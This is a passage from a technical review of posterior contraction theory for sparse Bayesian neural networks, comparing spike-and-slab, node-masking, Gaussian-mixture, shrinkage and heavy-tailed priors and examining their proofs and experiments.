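Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem calls for a prior that makes most weights exactly zero. Polson and Ročková therefore use a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution (the slab). They offer it as a Bayesian alternative to dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout averages over the thinned networks equally, whereas a posterior weights each sparse network by its probability given the data.

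### The prior

The depth is a fixed function of n and d,

$$L=8+(\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor+5)(1+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil),$$

and every hidden layer has 12dN units for some whole number N. A draw from the prior takes four steps:

1. Draw N from a Poisson distribution restricted to N ≥ 1, so that $\pi(N)=\lambda^N/\{(e^\lambda-1)N!\}$. This fixes the total number of possible weights, T.
2. Draw the number of nonzero weights s with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda_s s}$.
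3. Choose which s of the T weights are nonzero, with all $\binom Ts$ patterns equally likely.
4. Draw each nonzero weight uniformly from [−1,1].

The user picks the constants λ and $\lambda_s$. The model includes only networks whose values stay below a bound F, and it does not use the smoothness β.

With $\lambda_s=1$, practically every draw from this prior is a constant function when n = 1,000,000 and d = 2. The depth is then 56, and the output can depend on the input only if each of the 57 weight matrices has a nonzero entry. The prior probability of 57 or more nonzero weights is $e^{-57}$, or about $10^{-25}$. This does not prevent contraction, because 57 is tiny compared with $n\varepsilon_n^2$, which is in the hundreds of thousands here. A contraction theorem is therefore little evidence that a prior is sensible for small n.

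### The two theorems

Both of Polson and Ročková's theorems are for regression with fixed design and independent N(0,1) noise. They assume that $f_0$ is β-Hölder with β < d, that d stays fixed as n grows, and that $|f_0|\le F$ for a known bound F. Let $m_n=n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$, which is n times the square of the minimax rate.

The first theorem is for known β. It drops the priors on N and s and fixes N at order $m_n/\log n$ and s at order $m_n$. The posterior then contracts in the empirical $L^2$ distance at

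$$\varepsilon_n=n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^\delta n\qquad\text{for any }\delta>1.$$

The second theorem restores the priors on N and s and gives the same rate without using β.

The assumption β < d is restrictive in low dimensions. With one input, it excludes even Lipschitz functions (β = 1). The proof uses it because N is of order $m_n/\log n$, which gives an approximation error of order $N^{-\beta/d}$, or $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^{\beta/d}n$, and β < d keeps this below $\varepsilon_n$. We could drop the assumption by taking N of order $m_n$, but s would then grow by a factor of log n and the power of log n in the rate would rise to 3/2. In several dimensions, the theorem still covers much smoother functions than the results for Bayesian trees and forests. Those methods fit step functions and are near-minimax only for β up to 1, so Polson and Ročková expect networks to do better on very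 smooth targets.

### The proof when β is known

With N and s fixed, the sieve can be the whole model, so the remainder condition holds trivially. That leaves covering and prior mass.

For covering, Polson and Ročková use the bound

$$(s+1)\log\Big\{\frac{72}{\varepsilon_n}(L+1)(12dN+1)^{2(L+2)}\Big\}.$$

Here s is of order $m_n$, and the logarithm is of order L log N, which is log² n. The product $m_n\log^2n$ is below $n\varepsilon_n^2=m_n\log^{2\delta}n$ when δ > 1.

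To verify the prior mass condition, the proof multiplies the probability of the approximating network's pattern of nonzero weights by the probability that every weight is close enough to its target. The first factor is $1/\binom Ts$, which is bounded below using $T<(12dN)^{L+1}$. Both factors are at least $e^{-Cm_n\log^2n}$ for some $C$, so the condition also holds if $\delta>1$.

The bound on T is very loose. For β = 1, d = 2 and n = 1,000,000, N is about 72 and each layer has about 1,728 units. The network then has about 164 million possible weights, and log T is 19, whereas the bound gives 425. The precision of each nonzero weight does add about 425 to the negative log prior mass, while finding the right pattern adds only about 19 per nonzero weight, so nearly all of the total comes from precision.

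### A gap in the adaptive proof

When N and s are random, the proof needs a proper sieve. Polson and Ročková use the networks with $N\le N_n$ and $s\le s_n$, where $N_n$ is of order $n\varepsilon_n^2/\log n$ and $s_n=LN_n$ is of order $n\varepsilon_n^2$. The exponential prior on s gives probability of about $e^{-\lambda_s s_n}$ to $s>s_n$. The remainder condition requires this to be far below $e^{-(C+2)n\varepsilon_n^2}$, so $s_n$ must be at least a constant times $n\varepsilon_n^2$. The prior mass condition is easy to meet, since drawing suitable values of N and s adds only a term of order $m_n$.

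The problem is the covering condition. Taking logarithms in the printed bound gives, up to constants,

$$\log N_n+\log s_n+(L+2)(s_n+1)\log(dN_nL/\varepsilon_n).$$

Both L and the last logarithm are of order log n, and $s_n$ is of order $n\varepsilon_n^2$, so the last term is of order $n\varepsilon_n^2\log^2n$. The next line of the proof replaces it with $n\varepsilon_n^2$, which drops a factor of $\log^2 n$, about 191 at n = 1,000,000. The same expression caused no problem when β was known, because s was then only of order $m_n$.

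Increasing δ does not fix this on its own, because $s_n$ grows with $n\varepsilon_n^2$. But the argument of the previous section still works if we use two different rates. Keep the sieve and the prior mass condition at $\varepsilon_n$, and test only against functions farther than a multiple of $\varepsilon_n\log n$ from $f_0$. The log covering number is then of order $n(\varepsilon_n\log n)^2$, which is what the tests need at that distance. The lower bound on the denominator and the remainder condition are unchanged. The posterior therefore contracts at

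$$\varepsilon_n\log n=n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^{\delta+1}n,$$

so the log power is anything above 2 instead of anything above 1. The polynomial part of the rate is intact, and the prior still does not use β. A finer count might even recover the stated power, since the condition concerns only functions near $f_0$ and the proof covers the entire sieve.

In the conference version, Polson and Ročková state the theorem with the same sieve sizes and δ > 1, and put the proofs in a supplement. They remark there that adaptation leaves the rate unchanged, and suggest that a refined analysis could sharpen the rate for known β. With the corrected count, adaptation slows the rate by a factor of log n, at least by this argument.

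Polson and Ročková's corollary on network size states that the posterior probabilities of $N>N_n$ and $s>s_n$ both tend to zero. It requires only the prior mass and remainder conditions, not the covering condition. They interpret it as protection against overfitting, since the posterior concentrates on networks no larger than the optimal order. This order is optimal only up to logarithmic factors, because $s_n$ exceeds the size of the approximating network by a factor of $\log^{2\delta}n$, which is more than 190 at a million observations.

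### A stronger penalty on size

Lee and colleagues instead close the gap by changing the prior. They give $s$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda_H s\log^2 s)$ and the width $D$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda_N D\log^3 D)$. Each additional nonzero weight lowers the log prior by about $\log^2 n$, which matches the amount it adds to the log covering number. Their sieve allows $s$ up to order $m_n\log n$. The log covering number and the negative log prior probability that $s$ exceeds this bound are both of order $m_n\log^3 n$, so all three conditions hold with log power 3/2. They cite Polson and Ročková's adaptive theorem without discussing its covering bound. Their own theorem also covers random design and unknown noise variance, and does not require $\beta < d$.

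The slab does not have to be uniform. Lee and colleagues allow any slab with exponential tails whose density is at least $e^{-c\log^2 n}$ wherever the approximating network may have weights. This small density is enough because the precision of each weight already adds a term of order $\log^2 n$. A Gaussian slab satisfies both conditions, and the user no longer has to choose an interval long enough to contain the approximating weights. When the smoothness is known, they also allow a slab with polynomial tails, but the power of $\log n$ in the rate rises from 3/2 to 2.

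### Why the pattern is hard to compute with

Having to find the pattern of zero weights adds little statistical error, but a sampler has to move between patterns one step at a time. With 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a network has about a million weights and so about $10^{306{,}000}$ possible patterns. Lee and colleagues call the point mass at zero the main bottleneck of spike-and-slab priors.

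Polson and Ročková suggest replacing the point mass with a narrow continuous distribution. For a fixed architecture, one could then alternate between gradient descent with a separate penalty for each weight and updating the probability that each weight is negligible. Repeating this optimization with randomly reweighted observations would give approximate posterior draws. They do not test the prior or this procedure. Their only experiment provides evidence for the benefit of depth, by comparing two conventionally trained networks on a polynomial of two variables with 40,401 training points. A network with 11 layers and 39 units had a validation error of 0.011, compared with 0.09 for a single layer of 2,048 units.

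### Switching off whole nodes

*Masked Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets whole nodes to zero instead of individual weights. Each hidden node's output is multiplied by a mask equal to 0 or 1. Setting the mask to 0 removes the node along with all its incoming and outgoing weights. The remaining network is fully connected with narrower layers, so the natural approximation theorem to use is Kohler and Langer's.

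The full network has depth of order log n and $C_p\sqrt n$ nodes in each layer. The approximating network has width of order $(m_n/\log n)^{1/2}$, which is below $\sqrt n$ for every β, so the full network is always large enough to contain it. If $k_l$ is the number of active nodes in layer l, the prior is

$$\Pi(k_l)\propto\exp\{-(\lambda\log n)^5k_l^2\},$$

with all masks of the same size equally likely. The square appears because a layer with k nodes has about k² incoming weights. The weights themselves are independent draws from a density whose tails are eventually heavier than $x^{-\log x}$. Student and Cauchy densities qualify, but Gaussian and Laplace densities do not.

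The regression theorem uses the ordinary posterior and random design. It assumes that $f_0$ is β-Hölder with β < d and $|f_0|\le F$, and it uses networks with outputs clipped to [−F, F]. The noise variance is unknown but below a known maximum, and its prior density is positive up to that maximum. The joint posterior for the function and the variance then contracts at the rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^\gamma n$ for any γ > 5/2, with distance between functions measured in $L^2(P_X)$. Kong and colleagues also prove a version for classification.

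The tail condition is needed because the approximating weights can be as large as n. Each weight must then be within about $(n\cdot\text{width})^{-L}$ of its target, which adds a term of order log² n to the negative log prior mass. A density of $x^{-\log x}$ equals $e^{-\log^2n}$ at x = n, so the tail adds a term of the same order. Under a Laplace or Gaussian prior, a single weight of that size would add more than the total allowed, $n\varepsilon_n^2$.

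Heavy tails rule out a sieve of bounded weights, so Kong and colleagues limit only the widths in the sieve and measure its size through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points in input-output space that graphs of functions in the class can divide into "above" and "below" in every possible way. For ReLU networks with L layers and S weights, it is at most of order LS log S, however large the weights are. Because clipping keeps the functions bounded, a bound on the VC dimension gives a bound on the covering number.

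Clipping helps again in moving from the observed inputs to new ones. With probability tending to one, every network in the sieve satisfies

$$\|f-f_0\|^2_{L^2(P_X)}\le 2\|f-f_0\|_n^2+\varepsilon_n^2,$$

so contraction at the observed inputs carries over to $L^2(P_X)$ at the same rate.

The next table compares the three adaptive proofs. Every entry is a power of log n that multiplies $m_n$, where τ = γ − 5/2 lies between 0 and 1. A proof works if the log covering number is at most the allowance and the negative log prior probability outside the sieve is at least a sufficiently large multiple of the allowance.

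| Prior | Allowance $n\varepsilon_n^2$ | Outside the sieve | Log covering number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polson and Ročková | 2δ | 2δ | 2δ + 2 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kong and colleagues | 5 + 2τ | 5 + 3τ | 4 + 3τ |

The masked prior penalizes width so strongly that it easily satisfies the covering condition. But the same penalty applies to the approximating network and adds a term of order $m_n\log^5n$ to the negative log prior mass, which gives the rate its factor of $\log^{5/2}n$.

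These powers of $\log n$ matter at any realistic sample size. For β = 1 and d = 2, the minimax rate at a million observations is 0.032, ignoring constants. Multiplying it by $\log^{3/2}n$ gives 1.6, by $\log^2n$ gives 6.0, and by $\log^{5/2}n$ gives 22. The last product falls below 1 only at about $3\times10^{15}$ observations.

In their proof, Kong and colleagues also show that the posterior probability of having more than $C_p(m_n\log n)^{1/2}$ active nodes in any layer tends to zero. The full width has the same constant $C_p$, so for β = 1, d = 2 and n = 1,000,000, at most about 12 percent of the nodes in each layer should be active under the posterior.

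### Sampling the masks

Masking nodes rather than individual weights makes the search much smaller. Two layers of 1,000 nodes have $2^{2000}$, or about $10^{602}$, node masks. Nodes within a layer are also interchangeable under the prior, so any set of the right size can hold the approximating network. Only the two widths matter, so the prior mass calculation has no term for finding the right pattern. With a spike-and-slab prior on individual weights, the position of each nonzero weight matters, apart from relabelling the nodes.

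The sampler of Kong and colleagues alternates between updating the weights with the masks fixed, using a standard gradient-based method such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and updating the masks with the weights fixed. Each mask update proposes either a "birth", which switches on a few inactive nodes, or a "death", which switches off a few active ones. The sampler chooses births uniformly at random, because the data are uninformative about weights attached to an inactive node. For deaths it favours nodes whose masks hardly affect the log posterior ℓ, choosing node i with probability proportional to $\exp(-|\partial\ell/\partial m_i|/2)$. A Metropolis–Hastings step then accepts or rejects the proposal. One gradient gives all the death probabilities, whereas a proposal based on the exact change in ℓ would need a separate evaluation for each node.

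Kong and colleagues compared nine combinations of birth and death rules, and their own combination reduced the number of active nodes fastest during burn-in. This comparison measures how quickly the chain reaches small networks, not how well it explores them afterwards.

### The reported experiments

In a simulation with 20 observations of a noisy cubic function, the masked network's 95 percent predictive intervals covered 95.3 percent of new observations. The intervals from an unmasked Bayesian network with the same two layers of 1,000 nodes covered 98.6 percent and were too wide where data were sparse.

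Kong and colleagues averaged results on four standard regression data sets over 20 random splits into training and test data. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data set | Test error, unmasked | Test error, masked | Coverage, unmasked | Coverage, masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 3.41 (0.15) | 2.90 (0.14) | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| Concrete | 5.08 (0.18) | 4.91 (0.18) | 90.8% | 91.2% |
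| Energy | 0.591 (0.017) | 0.474 (0.015) | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Yacht | 0.675 (0.048) | 0.664 (0.044) | 97.7% | 95.3% |

The improvement in error is clear for Boston and Energy, but for Concrete and Yacht it is within one standard error. Each prediction used only 20 posterior draws.

The theorem holds for any positive λ, but the number of active nodes depends heavily on its value. On the Boston data, λ = 0.075 left 102 and 44 active nodes in the two layers, λ = 0.1 left 29 and 12, and λ = 0.125 left 11 and 5. The number is this sensitive because the penalty is proportional to the fifth power of λ, so raising λ from 0.075 to 0.125 makes the penalty nearly 13 times as strong. The test error varied much less, between 2.79 and 2.96, and was lowest for the smallest network.

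These values of λ also make the penalty far weaker than its asymptotic form would imply. With the roughly 450 training observations in the Boston data, $(\lambda\log n)^5$ is 0.09 for λ = 0.1 but about 8,500 for λ = 1. At λ = 1, a second node in a layer would lower the log prior by more than 25,000, and a better fit to 450 observations could hardly offset that.

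## Gaussian mixture and shrinkage priors that make weights small

Sun, Song and Liang (2021), in *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*, proved a contraction rate for a prior with a narrow distribution in place of the point mass at zero, as Polson and Ročková had suggested. Each weight comes independently from a wide Gaussian with probability λ and from a narrow one otherwise:

$$\theta_j\sim\lambda N(0,\sigma_1^2)+(1-\lambda)N(0,\sigma_0^2),\qquad \sigma_0<\sigma_1 .$$

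No weight is exactly zero, but if $\sigma_0$ is small enough, all the narrow weights together hardly affect the function.

### The assumed sparse network

The theorem assumes independent observations with random inputs that lie in $[-1,1]^d$ and have a density bounded by a constant that does not depend on n. It gives the same rate for regression with Gaussian noise of known variance and for binary outcomes modelled through the logit. The activation function must have slope at most 1 in absolute value, as ReLU and tanh do.

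The main assumption is about what Sun and colleagues call the true network. Take an architecture with L hidden layers, largest width w and T possible weights, and a target accuracy $\varpi_n$ that tends to zero. Among the permitted networks within $\varpi_n$ of $f_0$ in $L^2$ distance, the true network is the one with the fewest nonzero weights. It changes with n and need not equal $f_0$ for any n. If it has s nonzero weights and uses $d_0$ of the d inputs, the assumption is that

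$$s(L+1)\log n+s\log w+d_0\log d\ \le\ Cn^{1-\kappa}$$

for some small κ > 0, and that no weight exceeds E, which may grow like a power of n. (The paper writes r for s, H for L+1, L̄ for w, s for $d_0$ and p for d.) Under this assumption and conditions on the prior, the posterior contracts in Hellinger distance at a rate given by

$$\varepsilon_n^2\asymp\varpi_n^2+\frac{s(L+1)\log n+s\log w+d_0\log d}{n}.$$

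The expected posterior probability that the distance exceeds $4\varepsilon_n$ is exponentially small in $n\varepsilon_n^2$, so the posterior mean converges at the same rate when the functions are bounded.

The term $s(L+1)\log n$ comes from the precision that each weight needs, and $s\log w$ comes from choosing which connections to use. Choosing $d_0$ of the $d$ inputs adds at most $d_0\log d$. Suppose that ten weights and five of 1,000 inputs describe $f_0$ exactly, with two hidden layers of width at most 5 and $n = 10{,}000$. The three terms are 276, 16 and 35, and $\varepsilon_n$ is about 0.18, ignoring constants. With a million inputs, the last term would rise only to 69 and $\varepsilon_n$ to 0.19. The number of inputs can therefore grow almost exponentially with $n$, whereas Polson and Ročková keep it fixed.

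### Conditions on the mixing weight and the two variances

For some constants τ, α > 0, the prior has to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda&\lesssim\frac1{T\,(n^{L+1}wd)^{\tau}},\\
\frac{E}{\sqrt{(L+1)\log n+\log w}}&\lesssim\sigma_1\lesssim n^\alpha,\\
\sigma_0&\lesssim\frac1{\sqrt n\,T}\Big(\frac{L+1}{n\max(\sqrt n\,\sigma_1,E)}\Big)^{L+1}.
\end{aligned}$$

The condition on λ controls model size. Each additional wide weight lowers the log prior by at least a multiple of $(L+1)\log n$, which matches the amount it adds to the log covering number, so the gap in Polson and Ročková's adaptive proof does not arise. But the expected number of wide weights under the prior, Tλ, tends to zero, so a typical prior draw is nearly constant.

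The lower bound on $\sigma_1$ ensures that a weight as large as E is not too improbable. A Gaussian weight exceeds $\sqrt{2n}\,\sigma_1$ with probability below $e^{-n}$, so the sieve can exclude larger weights. The upper bound on $\sigma_1$ keeps the sieve manageable, because the logarithm of the remaining range is still of order log n.

The bound on $\sigma_0$ is strict because there are up to T narrow weights and later layers can amplify each of them. With this bound, the narrow weights add almost nothing to the negative log prior mass. Each weight stays within its tolerance with probability at least 1 − 1/T, so they all do with probability about $e^{-1}$ or more.

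### From the assumed network to the Hölder rate

The theorem bounds the error relative to the assumed network and does not show that a small, accurate network exists. For Hölder functions we have to add an approximation theorem. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, for a fixed number of inputs and a size parameter N, gives an error of order $N^{-\beta/d}$ with depth of order log n, width of order N, about N log n nonzero weights and no weight above 1. Substituting these gives

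$$\varepsilon_n^2\asymp N^{-2\beta/d}+\frac{N\log^3n}{n}.$$

Sun and colleagues quote the approximation theorem with N of order $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}/\log n$. For β ≤ d, that choice gives a rate of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log n$. Balancing the two terms exactly gives

$$\varepsilon_n=\Big(\frac{\log^3n}{n}\Big)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

which is never slower. With β = 1, d = 2 and n = 1,000,000, the balance is at N ≈ 19 and the rate is 0.23, compared with 0.44 for the quoted choice and 0.032 for the minimax rate, leaving out constants as before.

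The conditions on the prior depend on the architecture, E and n, but not on s or β. We can therefore fix one architecture that is large enough for every smoothness of interest, then choose N separately for each $f_0$. The same prior attains the near-minimax rate for every such $f_0$, so the theorem implies adaptation, although Sun and colleagues do not present it that way.

This substitution mostly rules out having many inputs. Sun and colleagues note that the constants in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem are acceptable only if d² is much smaller than log n, which is 13.8 for a million observations. But if $f_0$ depends on only a few of the inputs, the approximating network can leave out the rest. The exponent then contains $d_0$ instead of d, and the irrelevant inputs add only the term $d_0\log d$.

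The rate is also in Hellinger distance. To convert it to squared error, Sun and colleagues assume an activation function with values in [−1,1] and limit the last layer's weights to $[-F_n,F_n]$, which gives a bound of order $\varepsilon_n^2w^2F_n^2$. This bound does not apply to the Hölder substitution, which uses ReLU, an unbounded activation. Even if it did apply, w is of order N, so the factor w² would keep the bound from tending to zero for β ≤ d. Clipping the draws at a known bound on $|f_0|$ avoids both problems and changes the rate only by a constant.

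### Which connections are real

The mixture also gives a way to decide which connections the network needs. For a weight with value θ, the probability that it came from the wide Gaussian is

$$\Pr(\text{wide}\mid\theta)=\frac{\tilde b}{\tilde a+\tilde b},\qquad
\tilde a=\frac{1-\lambda}{\sigma_0}e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma_0^2},\qquad
\tilde b=\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_1}e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma_1^2}.$$

Averaging this over the posterior gives the connection's marginal inclusion probability. Sun and colleagues first choose a single representative for each set of networks that differ only in the order of their units or the scaling of their weights. They then select the connections whose inclusion probability exceeds 1/2.

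For this to work, $\sigma_0$ has to shrink as n grows. Suppose both variances stay fixed, with $\sigma_0=0.01$, $\sigma_1=1$ and λ = 1/2, and the data eventually show a weight to be zero. The odds for the narrow Gaussian at θ = 0 are 100 to 1, so the inclusion probability stays near 1 percent however much more data arrives. *Objective Bayesian Edge Screening and Structure Selection for Ising Networks* proves that selection with fixed variances is inconsistent in models of interacting binary variables, and that shrinking the narrow variance makes it consistent. Narisetty and He had already shown the same for linear regression.

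Sun and colleagues prove that the selected set equals the true network's set of connections with probability tending to one, under the identifiability condition $\rho(\varepsilon_n)\to0$. Here $\rho(\varepsilon_n)$ is the largest expected disagreement, over all connections, between posterior draws and the true network about whether a connection is present, counting only draws within $\varepsilon_n$ of the truth.

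The result relies mainly on this assumption, because the error in any inclusion probability is at most $\rho(\varepsilon_n)$ plus the posterior probability of networks farther than $\varepsilon_n$ from the truth, and contraction controls only the second term. The assumption is plausible if a small network generated the data. It is much harder to justify for a smooth $f_0$ that networks only approximate, since networks with slightly different numbers of units can fit about equally well. The result also concerns the inputs used by the true network, and Sun and colleagues do not establish when these are the same as the inputs on which $f_0$ depends.

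### Computing the selection

Sun and colleagues avoid posterior sampling. They use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior average by the value at a single mode $\hat\theta$. A connection then survives if

$$|\hat\theta_j|>\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_0\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2}}\sqrt{\log\Big(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\Big)} .$$

In one of their image-classification experiments, with $\sigma_1^2=0.02$, $\sigma_0^2=0.00004$ and $\lambda=10^{-6}$, the threshold is 0.037. The whole procedure is as follows:

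1. Train the dense network by stochastic gradient descent on the log posterior.
2. Set every weight below the threshold to zero.
3. Train the remaining weights a little longer.
4. Compute the Bayesian evidence, which scores the mode by its height and the volume around it.
5. Repeat from several random starting points, ten by default, and keep the network with the most evidence.

The error of the Laplace approximation is of order $s^4/n$, so $s$ has to be much smaller than $n^{1/4}$. The networks in the Hölder substitution have roughly $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ nonzero weights, which is below $n^{1/4}$ only for $\beta > 3d/2$. For less smooth functions, the contraction rate still holds, but this error bound no longer justifies using the Laplace approximation.

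One of the simulations tests recovery of a known network. The data come from

$$y=\tanh(2\tanh(2x_1-x_2))+2\tanh\big(\tanh(x_3-2x_4)-\tanh(2x_5)\big)+\xi,$$

with standard normal noise, and 995 irrelevant inputs accompany the five relevant ones. All inputs have pairwise correlations of about 0.5. Sun and colleagues generated ten data sets of 10,000 training observations each and fitted a tanh network with hidden layers of five and three units. The generating network uses three and two units and has ten connections, so the fitted architecture was already close to the right size. For comparison they ran Spinn, a method that penalizes the weights of a sparse-input network.

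| Method | Round of selection | False among selected | True connections missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixture | first | 37.7% | 0% |
| Gaussian mixture | after retraining | 15.2% | 0% |
| Spinn | first | 22.1% | 26% |
| Spinn | after retraining | 14.9% | 26% |

With the mixture prior, the fitted networks used exactly the five relevant inputs in every data set, and the squared prediction error was 1.041, compared with a noise variance of 1. The networks also kept superfluous connections. Sun and colleagues attribute these to the mixture's wider Gaussian, which was still too narrow and shrank the true weights, so extra connections compensated.

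The paper lists $\sigma_1=0.01$, $\sigma_0=0.0005$ and $\lambda=10^{-5}$ for this experiment, but the first two are probably variances. If $\sigma_1$ were a standard deviation, the generating network's weights would lower the log prior by 125,000, while even a perfect fit could raise the log likelihood by only about 45,000, because the signal never exceeds 3 in absolute value. On either reading, $\sigma_0$ is more than thirteen orders of magnitude above the theorem's upper bound, which is about $7\times10^{-18}$ for this architecture with weights up to 2, ignoring constants. The good results are therefore evidence for the method, but the contraction theorem does not explain them.

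### Companion papers

*Learning sparse deep neural networks with a spike-and-slab prior* (2022), by the same three authors, returns to a prior that can set weights exactly to zero. They prove posterior consistency and consistent structure selection under this prior, and test it on variable selection, network compression and calibration. They conclude from the experiments that sparsity is essential for improving both accuracy and calibration. In their earlier paper, they expected the theory to extend to a spike-and-slab prior with a Gaussian slab and a cap on the number of connections, but preferred the Gaussian mixture for computational reasons.

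Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021), in *Sparse Deep Learning*, go beyond rates and prove that the posterior of a prediction at a given input is asymptotically normal, with a standard deviation of order $n^{-1/2}$ when the network's size is fixed. The conditions are much stronger than for contraction. The disagreement $\rho(\varepsilon_n)$ must be of smaller order than 1/T, and every true weight must exceed a multiple of some $\delta_n$ that satisfies

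$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\lesssim\delta_n\lesssim\frac1{(ns)^{1/3}} .$$

Such a $\delta_n$ exists only if $s$ is at most of order $n^{1/8}$, which is 10 when $n$ is a hundred million. The normal limit is also centred at the true network's prediction, so the intervals are valid for $f_0$ only if the approximation error is well below $n^{-1/2}$.

Prior annealing finds the network by starting from an overparameterized one and gradually strengthening the prior during training. Purdue University's *On Statistical Inference with Sparse Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for a regression in which five of 2,000 inputs are relevant. The 95 percent prediction intervals had an average coverage of 94.72 percent over 100 training sets.

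Zhang, Sun and Liang (2024), in *Magnitude Pruning of Large Pretrained Transformer Models with a Mixture Gaussian Prior*, apply the same prior to language models with 110 to 400 million parameters. The prior acts as a penalty during training while a schedule gradually removes the smallest weights. On the MNLI benchmark, which tests inference between sentences, a model with 90 percent of its weights removed reached 85.2 percent accuracy, 3.5 points above the best competing method. They describe their consistency argument for transformers as loose, and their method computes a single mode rather than a posterior distribution.

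### General shrinkage priors and Besov functions

Lee and Lee (2022), in *Asymptotic Properties for Bayesian Neural Network in Besov Space*, replace the Gaussian mixture with any symmetric density g that decreases away from zero, and allow a larger class of target functions. A Hölder condition limits how much f can change near every input, whereas a function in the Besov space $B^\beta_{p,q}$ must satisfy such a limit only on average, in the $L^p$ norm. For example, shifting a step function of one variable by h changes it only on a set of length proportional to h. The average change is of order h, so the function has smoothness 1 for p = 1 despite its jumps. The index q makes a finer distinction that does not affect the rate.

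For bounded $f_0$ in this space with β > d·max(1/p − 1/2, 0), Lee and Lee obtain

$$\varepsilon_n=n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^{3/2}n$$

in the empirical $L^2$ distance. When p < 2, no estimator that is linear in the outputs, such as a kernel smoother, can match this. For β = p = q = 1 and one input, the best linear rate is $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for the network up to the logarithmic factor. Lee and colleagues later treated Besov functions of low intrinsic dimension.

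The theorem for shrinkage priors uses an approximating network with at most $s_n$ nonzero weights, none above $B_n$, and a threshold $a_n$ below which weights have a negligible effect. The prior must satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\frac{s_n}{T}\,e^{-Kn\varepsilon_n^2/s_n}\le\Pr(|\theta_j|>a_n)<\frac{s_n}{T},\\
&-\log g(B_n)\lesssim\log^2n,\\
&\Pr(|\theta_j|>B_n)=o\big(e^{-K_0n\varepsilon_n^2}\big),
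\end{aligned}$$

where K and $K_0$ are constants above 4. Lee and Lee summarize them as enough mass around zero, a tail thick enough to reach the true function, and a tail that is not too thick.

The two tail conditions rule out the Gaussian mixture. For β = 1, d = 1 and n = 10,000, log² n is 85 and $n\varepsilon_n^2$ is about 16,800. Ignoring constants, the density at $B_n$ must be at least $e^{-85}$, while the total probability beyond $B_n$ must be far below $e^{-16{,}800}$. A Gaussian tail cannot fall that abruptly. Lee and Lee's Gaussian mixture example meets only the conditions on mass near zero and on the far tail. The example that meets all three conditions mixes a narrow Gaussian with a uniform distribution on $[-B_n,B_n]$. Sun and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting the sieve extend beyond the largest weight the approximating network needs, which adds only a constant factor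 to the log covering number.

The upper end of the condition on $a_n$ also causes a difficulty. In Lee and Lee's mixture examples, the wide component has probability $s_n/T$, so about half of prior draws have more than $s_n$ large weights. The set of networks with at most $s_n$ large weights then has too little prior mass to serve as the sieve. Allowing up to about $\log^2 n$ times as many large weights would fix this, but by the argument used for Polson and Ročková's prior, it can slow the rate by up to a factor of $\log n$. Giving the wide component a much smaller probability, near the lower end of the permitted range, avoids this loss and resembles Sun and colleagues' choice of $\lambda$.

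The result for shrinkage priors is not adaptive because the prior depends on the unknown smoothness β. The size parameter $N_n=\lceil n^{d/(2\beta+d)}\rceil$ determines the width, $s_n$ and $B_n$, which in turn determine the scales of the mixture. Lee and Lee compute these scales for two classes of functions of one variable at n = 10,000. For β ≈ 0.63, the network has width 2,950 and the narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of about $10^{-283}$. For β = 1, the width is 1,100 and the standard deviation is about $10^{-256}$. Lee and Lee prove an adaptive theorem for priors that set weights exactly to zero, with a prior on N, but leave the adaptive version for shrinkage priors to future work.

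In double-precision arithmetic, the variances for these standard deviations round to zero, so in practice the prior is again a spike-and-slab prior, as Lee and Lee acknowledge. The recommended network size is just as impractical, since for β ≈ 0.63 it allows about 6.5 million nonzero weights for 10,000 observations. Lee and Lee note that much smaller networks approximate their test functions well enough.

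Sun and colleagues also have a version of their theorem for general continuous priors, which covers a mixture of two Laplace distributions. This version requires the probability of weights beyond some power of n to be far below $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$, which rules out Cauchy priors and all others with polynomial tails.

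## Heavy-tailed weights

Agapiou and Castillo (2023) showed in *Heavy-tailed Bayesian nonparametric adaptation* that the polynomial tails that Sun and colleagues rule out can be an advantage. Combined with a very small scale, these tails let the posterior adapt to unknown smoothness without a prior on the size of the model. Castillo and Egels then applied the idea to deep networks.

### Adaptation from the tails

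In Castillo's example of a function observed through its noisy coefficients (the white noise model, with noise of standard deviation $n^{-1/2}$), a Gaussian prior reaches the minimax rate only if the smoothness a that it presumes equals the true β. Write that prior as $f_k=\sigma_k\zeta_k$, with $\sigma_k=k^{-1/2-a}$ and independent $\zeta_k$. Agapiou, Dashti and Helin had allowed the $\zeta_k$ to have densities proportional to $\exp(-|x|^p/p)$ for p between 1 (Laplace) and 2 (Gaussian). When a exceeds β, the rate is then

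$$n^{-\beta/\{2\beta+1+p(a-\beta)\}} .$$

For β = 1, a = 3 and n = 1,000,000, Laplace tails improve the rate from 0.14 to 0.063. Setting p = 0 would give the minimax rate, 0.01, even though the prior is set for the wrong smoothness. The proof needs p ≥ 1, so this substitution is only formal, but it suggests that heavier tails might be enough for adaptation.

Agapiou and Castillo take $\zeta_k$ from a distribution with polynomial tails and finite variance, such as a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, and set the scales to $\sigma_k=e^{-(\log k)^2}$, which falls faster than any power of k. They proved that the ordinary posterior then contracts at $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ times a power of log n for every β > 0. If instead $\sigma_k=k^{-1/2-a}$, the posterior adapts only for β up to a. Scales that are too large therefore slow the rate, while heavy tails limit the harm from scales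 that are too small.

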